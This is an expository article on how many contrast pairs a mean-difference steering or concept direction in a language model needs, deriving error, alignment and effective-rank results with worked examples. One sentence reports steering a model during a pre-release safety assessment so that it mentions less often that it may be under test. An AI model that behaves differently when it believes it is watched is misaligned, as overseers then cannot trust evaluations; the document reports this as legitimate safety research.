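# How Many Examples Does a Mean-Difference Concept Direction Need? Estimation Error When Activation Noise Is Uneven Across Directions

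## What is a mean-difference direction, and what counts as estimating it well?

A mean-difference direction is a vector that represents, inside a language model, the difference between text that shows a concept and text that does not. The concept may be a sentiment, a habit such as flattering the user, or a preference such as taking a small reward now over a large one later. To compute the vector, researchers run both kinds of text through the model, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), average them for each kind of text, and subtract one average from the other. To detect the concept in a new text, they measure how far the model's activations on that text lie along the vector. To steer the model towards the concept, they add the vector to the activations while the model writes. The method takes little compute because it requires only averages and no training. The quality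 of the vector depends on which examples researchers use and how many.

### Activations and contrast pairs

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of d numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, keeping d the same. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so each list comes to depend on all the text before it. An *activation* is the list at one layer and one token position. Researchers usually record it from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2-XL, released in 2019, has d = 1,600. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that many steering papers use, has 32 layers and d = 4,096.

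A *contrast pair* is two inputs that, ideally, differ only in whether they show the concept. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for "myopic reward", the preference for small immediate rewards. Both inputs ask whether the model would prefer (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars now. One input then ends in "Answer: (B", the myopic choice, and the other in "Answer: (A". Braun runs the model on each input separately and records the layer 13 activation at the position of the final letter. Since the two inputs are identical up to that letter, subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic of money and the layout of the question.

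The remaining difference reflects both myopia and the difference between the letters B and A, which has nothing to do with rewards. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their pairs in the same format and found that the activations always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. A single pair contains the full letter difference, but it cancels in the average over a balanced set of pairs because its sign flips when the myopic answer is (A) instead of (B).

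### The true direction and the estimate

Write h⁺ for the activation on the input that shows the concept and h⁻ for the activation on its partner. Imagine the whole population of pairs from which the examples come, and let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the averages of h⁺ and h⁻ over that population. These are the two class means, and the *true direction* is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Nobody observes δ. A researcher has n pairs and computes the *estimated direction*

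δ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁻.

The second equality only regroups the terms of a sum, which is why some papers describe the direction as the average of pair differences and others as the difference between class averages. For example, suppose there are two pairs in two dimensions. The first has h⁺ = (5, 3) and h⁻ = (2, 2), so its difference is (3, 1). The second has h⁺ = (4, 0) and h⁻ = (3, 1), so its difference is (1, −1). The average of these differences is (2, 0). The class averages are (4.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 1.5), and their difference is also (2, 0).

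Shuffling the partners in a finished dataset therefore leaves δ̂ unchanged, but the pairing still matters for estimating how noisy δ̂ is. Two activations on the same question share a good deal that cancels in their difference. Shuffling removes most of this cancellation, so the differences would vary more and overstate the noise.

δ belongs to one layer, one token position and one population of texts. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the layer and the position in its notation and extracts the vector just before the answer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) instead averages activations over every token of a response, and keeps only the pairs in which a second model rates the positive response at 50 or more out of 100 for the trait and the negative one below 50. These are different targets. More pairs bring δ̂ closer to whichever δ the design defines, and never from one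 δ to another.

### The noise and its shape

Each pair difference equals δ plus a deviation specific to that pair. The *pair-difference covariance*, Σ_D, describes how large these deviations are in each direction.

Suppose d = 2, the first axis represents the answer letter and the second represents myopia, and the population consists of four equally common pair differences: (3, 3), (3, 1), (−3, 3) and (−3, 1). Their mean is δ = (0, 2), and they deviate from it by ±3 along the letter axis and ±1 along the myopia axis. The diagonal of a covariance matrix holds the variance along each axis, which is the average squared deviation, so the diagonal entries here are 9 and 1. The off-diagonal entries hold the average product of the deviations on two axes, which is positive if the deviations tend to rise and fall together and is zero in this example.

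In real models, neither the letter nor myopia has its own axis. If we turn the axes of the example by 45 degrees, the same four differences produce a covariance matrix with 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the other two, although the noise itself has not changed. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the perpendicular directions along which the deviations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them, which are 9 and 1 in either set of axes. The *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so it is 10 in either case.

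The trace is the average squared distance between a single pair difference and δ, so it measures the total noise per pair. In this small population, each of the four differences lies at a squared distance of exactly 10. The trace doesn't show how the noise is spread across directions. Eigenvalues of 5 and 5 would also add up to 10, but the noise would then be equally strong in every direction. When a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, the covariance is *anisotropic*.

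The trace also appears in the best argument for aiming at δ in the first place. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, ask which fixed vector v, added to every h⁻, brings it closest on average to its partner h⁺ in squared distance. Their theorem gives v = δ as the answer. The reason is visible once the average splits into two parts:

average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² = trace(Σ_D) + ‖δ − v‖².

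The trace does not depend on v, and the other part is zero when v = δ. But the theorem concerns the population average. Steering with the estimate δ̂ adds ‖δ − δ̂‖², which the theorem does not quantify.

### From one pair to hundreds

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier uses of the same arithmetic outside language models, including image generators, in which a shift along one direction produces smiles, and sums and differences of word vectors. Its own method, Activation Addition, uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations of a new prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a vector from the contrast between "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of continuations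 that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent at the best layer.

Panickssery and colleagues objected that a single pair works for only some behaviours and depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Their method, Contrastive Activation Addition (released in December 2023 and published in 2024), averages over many pairs. They used from 290 pairs for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to 1,000 each for hallucination and sycophancy. They argue, in passing, that hundreds of varied pairs reduce the noise in the vector.

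Researchers still use mean differences on newer models. The method's names are no longer always kept distinct, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats DiffMean, ActAdd and CAA as one method, whether it uses a single pair or many. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds each of its directions from about 50 pairs, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses mean differences for its own vectors. In their safety assessment before Claude Sonnet 4.5's release in 2025, Anthropic's researchers steered the model with vectors from contrast pairs, among others. Hua recounts on the Alignment Forum that this reduced how often the model's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test.

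*The Assistant Axis* (2026), also from Anthropic, combines reading and steering. The *assistant axis* is the mean difference between a model's activations as its default Assistant and its activations in other roles, drawn from 275 character types. The researchers measure how far each activation lies along this axis and raise any value below a threshold to that threshold, so that the model stays in its usual character.

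### Three standards of accuracy

The simplest standard is the *squared distance* ‖δ̂ − δ‖², which counts errors in both length and direction. Length matters to anyone who adds the vector at a fixed multiple, because an estimate twice as long as δ steers twice as strongly as intended.

*Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between δ̂ and δ. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. This makes it the natural standard when researchers rescale their vectors anyway, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* does by setting each to length one. With δ = (0, 2), the estimates (0, 4) and (2, 2) both lie at a squared distance of 4 from the truth, but their alignments are 1 and about 0.71, respectively.

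A small squared distance guarantees good alignment. If it is a tenth of the squared length of δ, the alignment is at least about 0.95. Good alignment does not guarantee a small squared distance, as (0, 4) shows. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in absolute value, so an alignment of 0.5 is far above chance, even though the vectors are 60 degrees apart.

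A vector can also be judged by how well it works in practice, either for steering the model or for reading a concept from its activations. For steering, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) takes the gap between the model's scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that does not, and averages it over prompts. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line when this average is plotted against steering strength. Braun computes the slope from seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and also counts the test prompts on which steering pushes the model the wrong way. An average can hide many such prompts. For reading, one projects the activations onto the vector and compares the gap between the two classes with the spread within each. Less formally, Panickssery and colleagues coloured the tokens of a reply by their similarity to the refusal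 vector, and found positive similarity for "I cannot help".

A vector poorly aligned with δ may still steer the output if its error has little effect on what the model writes. Even a perfect estimate of δ may steer poorly. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, and δ includes those differences. Braun attributes much unreliable steering to behaviours that no single straight direction represents well.

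Researchers can directly measure only the practical standard, because δ is unknown. To report an alignment, they must replace δ with another vector, usually one estimated from a larger sample, which has its own error.

### Thousands of dimensions, hundreds of pairs

Braun uses 250 pairs per vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The 50 pairs in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* would be about one for every 82 dimensions in a space of that size. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) report diminishing returns from about 80 examples onwards.

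The common rule of thumb that one needs at least as many samples as dimensions is sound for some problems. A linear regression with d unknown coefficients and fewer than d observations has infinitely many solutions that fit perfectly. Similarly, a covariance matrix estimated from 250 pairs in 4,096 dimensions has at least 3,847 eigenvalues that are exactly zero, whatever the true eigenvalues are, so any method that must invert the matrix fails.

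The rule seems just as demanding for δ̂, which has 4,096 coordinates, each with its own error, and the squared errors add up. δ̂ is also a combination of 250 pair differences, so it must lie in a subspace of at most 250 dimensions. If that subspace were random, it would contain on average only 6 per cent of the squared length of δ, and the best vector inside it would have an alignment of roughly 0.25. An alignment of 0.95 would take nearly 3,700 pairs. By this reasoning, Contrastive Activation Addition should hardly work at all, especially with a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate".

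The rule of thumb is weak because it treats the subspace as random. Every pair difference is δ plus noise, so the subspace leans towards δ from the start. How far it leans depends on the length of δ relative to the noise, and the rule includes neither.

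## How does the error depend on sample count, signal strength and total noise?

The calculation takes only a few lines once it includes the length of δ and the size of the noise, and the number of dimensions no longer appears in it.

### The squared error of an average

Let eᵢ be the deviation of pair i, which is its difference hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ minus δ. Over the population these deviations average to zero, by the definition of δ. The error of the estimate is the average deviation in the sample:

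δ̂ − δ = (1/n)(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ).

The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of all their inner products, including the product of each vector with itself. (An inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.) So

‖δ̂ − δ‖² = (1/n²) × [the sum of ‖eᵢ‖² over all i + the sum of eᵢ·eⱼ over all i ≠ j].

Now imagine drawing n pairs again and again, and average both sides over the draws. Each ‖eᵢ‖² averages to trace(Σ_D), the total noise per pair. There are n such terms. Each product eᵢ·eⱼ averages to zero, because the two pairs are independent and each deviation has mean zero. What remains is n × trace(Σ_D)/n²:

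**average of ‖δ̂ − δ‖² = trace(Σ_D)/n.**

We can check this on the small population used earlier, which has deviations of ±3 along the letter axis and ±1 along the myopia axis. The trace of its covariance matrix is 9 + 1 = 10. In a sample of two pairs, the letter deviations cancel half the time and otherwise average to 3 or −3, so the mean square of their average is 4.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for the myopia axis. The total is 5, which is the trace divided by the number of pairs.

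The identity is exact for every n ≥ 1, even when n is far smaller than d, and the noise need not be Gaussian. The derivation assumes only that the pairs are independent, come from the population that defines δ, and have finite variance. The dimension d enters the identity only through the trace, which sums the variances of the d coordinates. A wider model may well have a larger trace, but it may also have a longer δ, so the error relative to the signal need not grow.

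Of the three conditions, independence is the most likely to fail in practice. Researchers often write pairs from a template or ask a model to paraphrase a few originals, and pairs based on the same question tend to deviate from δ in similar ways. The product eᵢ·eⱼ for two different pairs then has a positive average. If that average is 1 per cent of trace(Σ_D) in a set of 100 pairs, the expected squared error is almost twice trace(Σ_D)/n, the value for independent pairs.

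### Pairs and separate samples

Suppose a researcher collects n texts that show the concept and, separately, n texts that do not. Write Σ₊ and Σ₋ for the covariance matrices of the activations in the two classes. The two sample averages are independent, so their covariances add, and δ̂ has covariance (Σ₊ + Σ₋)/n. With classes of unequal size, the expected squared error is

trace(Σ₊)/n₊ + trace(Σ₋)/n₋.

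The smaller class can dominate this sum, and extra texts in the larger class do nothing about it.

For contrast pairs, the covariance of δ̂ is Σ_D/n, and Σ_D contains two further terms:

Σ_D = Σ₊ + Σ₋ − C − Cᵀ.

Here C is the cross-covariance, which records how the deviation of h⁺ from its class mean varies together with the deviation of h⁻ from its own, and Cᵀ is its transpose. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, write out the same identity for paired activations, and point out that nobody can infer the paired covariance from one class alone. Taking traces gives

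trace(Σ_D) = trace(Σ₊) + trace(Σ₋) − 2 trace(C),

where trace(C) is the average inner product between the deviations of two partners. Pairing therefore reduces the total noise exactly when partners tend to deviate in the same direction.

Paired texts usually share some of their noise when they contain the same long question. Suppose the noise covariance of each class has a trace of 250, of which 200 comes from topic and layout that paired texts share. Separate samples then have a total noise of 250 + 250 = 500. In pairs, the shared part cancels, leaving 500 − 400 = 100, so separate sampling would need five times as many texts for the same accuracy.

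If the partners have nothing in common, trace(C) is zero and pairing neither helps nor hurts. This could happen when a model freely writes two long responses to the same prompt, because averaging over tokens may leave little of the prompt's effect.

Pairing can also add noise. In the multiple-choice format, one partner ends in A whenever the other ends in B, so their letter components deviate in opposite directions. If the letter in the small example shifts h⁺ by 1.5 one way and h⁻ by 1.5 the other, its variance is 2.25 in each class, or 4.5 in total for separate samples. The pair difference shifts by ±3, which gives a variance of 9. Pairing therefore doubles the letter noise, the largest increase it can cause, although it still removes the noise from the shared question. Balancing the letters in advance removes the letter noise if the letter effect is the same in every pair. The error is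 then smaller than trace(Σ_D)/n, which assumes that the letter order is random.

### A measured case, with one class held fixed

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) studies how much these vectors change when researchers redraw the examples. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates a network's activations on examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from its activations on random inputs. The original method trains a linear classifier to find this direction, and some later versions use the difference of means. For the difference of means, the paper's Theorem 3 gives a total variance of trace(Σ_z)/N, where N is the number of random examples and Σ_z is their covariance matrix. The proof is the argument above, applied to one class.

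They tested the decay in models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The text models included SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. For each N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors, each from a fresh random sample, and summed the variance of each coordinate across the 50 vectors. They repeated this ten times. The total variance fell roughly as 1/N in all four kinds of data, for trained classifiers as well as for mean differences.

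The error of the mean difference followed 1/N most closely. For two layers of a sentiment classifier, fitting a/N + b gave a = 2.42 and a = 3.27, with b below a millionth in both. With some trained classifiers, the error levelled off as N grew. For one layer of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, the fit for logistic regression was 6.72/N + 0.0788, so at N = 300 the constant term was more than three times as large as the 1/N term.

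The close fit for mean differences confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about neural networks, because the formula provably holds for any population when samples are drawn independently, as they were in this experiment. The experiment also shows that the constant in front of 1/N changes with the layer, the model and the scaling of the activations, so a sample size that suits one layer may not suit another.

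A more serious limit is that the concept examples stay fixed while N grows. With x̄ for the average of those examples and μ_z for the population mean of the random inputs, the vector converges to x̄ − μ_z. This differs from the true direction by the error in x̄, which no number of random examples reduces. If the m concept examples are themselves a random sample, the full expected squared error is

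trace(Σ₊)/m + trace(Σ_z)/N.

Wenkmann and Garreau mention that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 examples. Suppose m = 50 and both traces equal T. Raising N from 30 to 300 cuts the measured variance by 90 per cent, but the full error falls by only 56 per cent, from 0.053T to 0.023T, and no increase in N can bring it below 0.02T. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau vary the number of concept examples instead of N, and the vectors generally become more stable as that number grows.

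They also studied the stability of a score computed with the vector, which is the share of inputs in a class for which a small step along the vector raises the network's output for that class. In most settings, the score's variance stayed about constant even as the vector became more stable. They attribute this largely to inputs whose response is close to zero, because the score counts only the sign of each response and a tiny change in the vector can flip it.

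### From distance to angle

The alignment between δ̂ and δ depends on the length of δ̂ as well as on its error. Write ē for the average deviation, so that δ̂ = δ + ē. Then

‖δ̂‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2 δ·ē + ‖ē‖².

The middle term averages to zero and ‖ē‖² averages to trace(Σ_D)/n, so the squared length of the estimate averages to ‖δ‖² + trace(Σ_D)/n. The estimate tends to be too long, but the inner product δ̂·δ averages to exactly ‖δ‖², so the excess does not lie along δ. Adding δ̂ to activations therefore applies the intended push along δ on average, plus a push in directions unrelated to δ.

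The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is δ̂·δ divided by the product of their lengths. Replacing δ̂·δ and ‖δ̂‖² by their averages gives

cosine ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖ × √(‖δ‖² + trace(Σ_D)/n)) = **1/√(1 + ν/n)**,

where

ν = trace(Σ_D)/‖δ‖²

is the *noise-to-signal ratio*. It has no units: multiplying all activations by ten multiplies the trace and the squared length by a hundred each. Geometrically, δ and the typical error form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle with δ̂ as the long side, and the tangent of the angle at δ is √(ν/n).

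Replacing these random quantities with their averages is the approximate step. It is accurate when neither quantity varies much from one sample to the next, which requires the noise to be spread over many directions (as measured by the effective rank), with little of it along δ.

*Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) derives the same formula as a limit for two separately sampled Gaussian classes, as the dimension grows and the sample sizes stay fixed. It assumes that the squared distance between the class means grows in proportion to the dimension and that no small set of directions dominates the noise. The angle then converges to a constant whose cosine, after a change of notation, is 1/√(1 + ν/n), where ν includes the noise from sampling the classes separately. The theorem covers a family of directions whose limiting case is the mean difference. The limiting angle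 lies strictly between 0 and 90 degrees because signal and noise grow together.

For a finite number of dimensions, Wang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests*, gives an exact result for Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction. In the notation used here, the average of 1 − cosine² is

(d − 1) × average of 1/(d + 2K),

where K is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean nd/(2ν). If d is large, K stays close to its mean, and putting the mean in its place gives back the simple formula. With ν = 25, n = 100 and d = 4,096, the root-mean-square cosine from Wang's expression and the simple formula agree to four decimal places, at 0.8944. With the same ν and n but only two dimensions, Wang's expression gives about 0.94. The approximation is poor there because the squared length of the error varies widely between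 samples.

The average of 1 − cosine² is at most ν/n, for any shape of noise and any d. This bound is weaker than the approximate result but needs no approximation. The distance from δ to the nearest point on the line through δ̂ is ‖δ‖ times the sine of the angle between them. Since δ̂ is also on that line, this distance is at most ‖δ̂ − δ‖. Squaring both sides, dividing by ‖δ‖² and averaging gives the bound. At ν = 25 and n = 100, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.87, slightly below the approximate 0.89.

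### How many pairs a given alignment takes

Solving the cosine formula for n gives the number of pairs needed to reach a target cosine c:

n ≈ ν × c²/(1 − c²).

The table lists the multiplier of ν for several targets, and the resulting number of pairs for two values of ν, rounded up.

| Target cosine | Angle | Multiplier of ν | Pairs if ν = 25 | Pairs if ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.33 | 9 | 34 |
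| 0.80 | 37° | 1.8 | 45 | 178 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 4.3 | 107 | 427 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 9.3 | 232 | 926 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 49 | 1,232 | 4,926 |

The column for ν = 25 corresponds to an example used throughout. In this example, trace(Σ_D) = 100 and the squared length of δ is 4, so ν = 100/4 = 25. The noise in a single pair has a typical length of 10, while the signal has length 2.

One pair gives a cosine of about 0.20, or an angle of 79 degrees. That cosine is still more than ten times the typical size for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Ten pairs give 0.53, 25 pairs give 0.71, and 100 pairs give 0.89. At 100 pairs the expected squared error is 100/100 = 1, a quarter of the squared length of δ. Another 100 pairs raise the cosine only to 0.94. Each added pair helps less than the one before, and once the angle is small, halving it takes about four times as many pairs.

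With 250 pairs, the formula gives 0.95, whereas the argument from random subspaces gave 0.25 in 4,096 dimensions. For 0.25 to be right, ν would have to be about 3,850, which means the noise in a typical pair would be about 62 times as long as the signal.

Halving the length of δ quadruples the number of pairs needed for a given alignment, because ν is inversely proportional to the squared length. If δ has length 1 instead of 2 and the noise stays the same, ν rises from 25 to 100, and an alignment of 0.89 takes 400 pairs instead of 100. Doubling the trace only doubles the number of pairs. If δ has length 2 and pairing reduces the trace from 500 to 100, as in the earlier case of shared questions, separate samples would have ν = 125 and need about 1,160 texts per class for an alignment of 0.95, compared with 232 pairs.

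A researcher needs to know ν to use the table. The obvious estimate is too low because it divides the sample variance by ‖δ̂‖², which exceeds ‖δ‖² by trace(Σ_D)/n on average. In the running example with ten pairs, ‖δ̂‖² averages 4 + 10 = 14, so the obvious estimate would be near 7 instead of 25. Wang's test statistic for separately sampled classes removes the same excess by subtracting each class's estimated covariance trace divided by its sample size. For pairs, the correction is to subtract trace(S_D)/n from ‖δ̂‖², where S_D is the sample covariance of the pair differences, computed with n − 1 in the denominator. The corrected value equals ‖δ‖² on average, though it can be negative with few pairs and a weak signal.

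Checking an estimate against another estimate can also mislead. Two vectors from separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of about 1/(1 + ν/n) with each other. This is the square of each vector's alignment with δ, so the comparison understates that alignment. At ν = 25 and n = 100, the cosine between them is 0.80, although each has an alignment of 0.89. If the reference vector comes from a larger set that includes the smaller one, the comparison overstates the alignment, because the two vectors share part of their noise. At the same ν, a vector from 100 pairs has a cosine of about 0.95 with a vector from 200 pairs that include them, but only 0.89 with δ.

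### The worst case for any estimator

All these numbers describe the plain average. If nothing is known about δ and the noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ_D, no other estimator can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer pairs. A classical result shows that, for any estimator, the supremum of the expected squared error over all δ is at least trace(Σ_D)/n. The average has an expected squared error of exactly trace(Σ_D)/n for every δ.

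The proof compares the worst case with an average case. Suppose δ is itself random, with an independent Gaussian coordinate of mean zero and variance s² along each eigenvector of Σ_D. The worst error of any estimator is at least as large as its average error over these random values of δ. The estimator with the smallest average error is known: along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, it shrinks the corresponding coordinate of δ̂ towards zero, and its average squared error there is

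(λ/n) × s²/(s² + λ/n).

Shrinking halves the error if s² equals λ/n, but reduces it by only 1 per cent if s² is 99 times λ/n, and the gain vanishes as s² grows without limit. In that limit, the errors along all eigenvectors add up to trace(Σ_D)/n, so no estimator can have a lower worst-case error. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) uses the same comparison to find the lowest achievable worst-case error in linear regression. The bound still holds if non-Gaussian noise is also allowed, because an estimator must still handle the Gaussian case.

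The argument lets δ be arbitrarily long, but Wang has a corresponding result for the angle with the length held fixed. Under Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, the average rescaled to length one has the smallest possible worst-case squared angular error, so knowing δ's length does not make a smaller worst-case error possible. Training a classifier is not guaranteed to do better either. *Comparison of binary discrimination methods for high dimension low sample size data* (Bolivar-Cime and Marron, 2013) compares the mean difference with the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and three other methods on Gaussian data with a common diagonal covariance matrix. As the dimension grows with the sample sizes fixed, the mean difference, the support vector machine and two of the other methods become equivalent under suitable conditions.

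The bound is for the worst-case δ, so a particular δ may be easier to estimate. An estimator that correctly assumes some structure in δ, such as having only a few nonzero coordinates, can need far fewer pairs.

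## What does the effective rank of the noise change, and what does it leave alone?

The expected squared error, trace(Σ_D)/n, depends on the eigenvalues of Σ_D only through their sum. Noise that lies almost entirely in one direction gives the same average squared error as noise with the same total variance spread over thousands of directions. How the noise is spread does affect the direction of the error and how much its size varies from one set of pairs to the next.

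### Three ways to count noisy directions

Write λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d for the eigenvalues of Σ_D, and λ₁ for the largest. The *effective rank* is

r = trace(Σ_D)/λ₁.

The effective rank of Σ_D equals d when all eigenvalues are equal, and 1 when only one is nonzero. *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016) uses the related term *stable rank*, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The effective rank of Σ_D is the stable rank of its square root.

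The *participation ratio* uses every eigenvalue:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is k. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) uses PR to count the directions that small language models occupy in their residual streams, and traces the measure to physics and the study of neural populations.

A third count comes from entropy. Divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get its share pᵢ of the total noise, and compute

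exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to the share of each image, such as a river or a weaver, in language models' metaphors about time. A value of 3 means that the images are as varied as three equally common ones. Some papers also call the entropy version the effective rank, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula.

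The eigenvalues 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 sum to 10, so the effective rank r is 10/5 = 2. Their squares sum to 32, so PR is 100/32, or about 3.1. Their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.2 and three times 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.36 and a count of e^1.36, or about 3.9. The three counts have this order, from smallest to largest, for every spectrum, with ties when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. The effective rank is the smallest because it compares the total with only the largest eigenvalue, and the entropy count is the largest because it gives small eigenvalues more weight than the other two do. PR never exceeds r², so a spectrum with r near 1 also has PR near 1.

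### What is held fixed

The trace is r times λ₁ by definition, so

**average of ‖δ̂ − δ‖² = r·λ₁/n.**

Fewer pairs are enough when the noise has low effective rank, provided λ₁ stays the same. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions. The trace is then 4,096, so an expected squared error of 1 takes 4,096 pairs. If only 100 of those directions carry noise, still with variance 1 each, it takes 100 pairs.

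The total noise is the product of λ₁ and r, so if it stays the same, λ₁ has to rise as r falls. A trace of 100 can come from 100 directions with variance 1, or from a spectrum with λ₁ = 50 and r = 2. Both need 100 pairs for an expected squared error of 1.

The confusion probably arises because many theorems in high-dimensional statistics measure error relative to λ₁, and on that scale the effective rank does replace d. For a concept direction, the relevant scale is the squared length of δ, and the noise-to-signal ratio is ν = r·λ₁/‖δ‖². An effective rank of 5 therefore doesn't determine how many pairs a given alignment takes, because that number also depends on λ₁/‖δ‖².

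In real data, too, total variance can be low while effective rank is high. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics, 50 times per model and topic, and turned each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model. The answers about time had the third-lowest total variance, but time was among the two most varied topics by effective rank and participation ratio, because the small scatter around the common river metaphor points in many directions. These vectors are embeddings of whole answers, not activation differences, but they show that total variance and effective rank can't substitute for each other.

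*High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) uses the argument behind trace(Σ_D)/n to show that, in any number of dimensions, any weighted average of points inside a ball of radius 1 is within 1/√k of the plain average of some k of those points. By the same argument, if no pair difference is longer than L, the expected squared error is at most L²/n, whatever the spectrum of Σ_D.

### The spread between samples

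An expected error is an average over many possible sets of pairs, and a researcher has only one. With Gaussian noise, the error along the i-th eigenvector is √(λᵢ/n) times a standard normal variable zᵢ, and the zᵢ are independent. So

‖δ̂ − δ‖² = (1/n)(λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λ_d z_d²).

Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. The mean of the sum is trace(Σ_D)/n, as before, and its variance is 2(λ₁² + … + λ_d²)/n². Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

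**relative standard deviation of the squared error = √(2/PR).**

The number of pairs cancels. Collecting more of them shrinks the error but leaves its relative spread as it was.

For noise of any other shape with finite fourth moments, the exact relative variance is

(1 − 1/n) × 2/PR + variance of ‖e‖² / (n × trace(Σ_D)²),

where e is the deviation of a single pair. The small letter-and-myopia population provides a check. Its eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so 2/PR = 1.64, and every deviation has a squared length of exactly 10, so the second term is zero. For two pairs the formula gives 0.82. The squared error in that case is 0, 1, 9 or 10 with equal probability, which has mean 5 and variance 20.5, and 20.5/25 is 0.82. As n grows, the second term vanishes and the Gaussian formula takes over, although this can take a long time if a few pairs have enormous deviations.

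The running example has a trace of 100, δ of length 2 and 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions. The table compares two spectra for Gaussian noise with that trace. The *even* spectrum has 4,096 equal eigenvalues. The *spiked* spectrum has one eigenvalue of 50 and 4,095 equal eigenvalues that sum to 50.

| | Even spectrum | Spiked spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.024 | 50 |
| Effective rank | 4,096 | 2 |
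| Participation ratio | 4,096 | 4.0 |
| Entropy-based count | 4,096 | 128 |
| Expected squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Relative standard deviation | 2% | 71% |
| Middle 90% of squared errors | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.50 to 2.42 |

With the even spectrum, every researcher who collects 100 pairs gets nearly the same error, because thousands of small independent contributions average out. With the spiked spectrum, the 4,095 small directions contribute an almost constant 0.5 to the squared error, and the dominant direction contributes 0.5 times the square of a single standard normal variable. The median squared error is about 0.73, below the mean of 1, but some researchers will get much larger errors.

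### A signal across or along the dominant noise

How this spread affects alignment depends on the direction of δ. Suppose first that δ is perpendicular to the dominant direction of the spiked spectrum. All the variable error then turns δ̂ away from δ. The median alignment is about 0.92, but one in twenty sets of pairs gives an alignment below 0.79. Under the even spectrum, the alignment stays close to 0.89.

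If δ instead lies exactly along the dominant direction, the large error changes the length of δ̂ but hardly affects its direction. The component of δ̂ along δ is 2 plus a normal error with standard deviation 0.71, and the perpendicular error has a nearly constant length of 0.71. The median alignment rises to 0.94. But the component along δ ranges from 0.84 to 3.16 in the middle 90 per cent of samples, so two researchers who add their vectors at the same multiple may push the model along δ with strengths that differ almost fourfold. Rescaling the vectors to length one removes most of that difference. It doesn't correct their direction, though, and when the component along δ is small, the perpendicular error dominates. About one sample in twenty has an alignment below 0.76.

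The expected squared error is 1 in both cases. The simple cosine formula also gives 0.89 in both, because it doesn't include the angle between δ and the noise. That angle matters again when someone uses the vector to read a concept from individual texts, because noise along the vector makes the two classes overlap.

### A bound for the unlucky cases

To choose n with some safety, one wants a distance that the error exceeds only with a small probability p. For Gaussian noise, Lugosi and Mendelson (2017), in *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector*, give a standard bound. With probability at least 1 − p,

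**‖δ̂ − δ‖ ≤ √(trace(Σ_D)/n) + √(2λ₁ ln(1/p)/n).**

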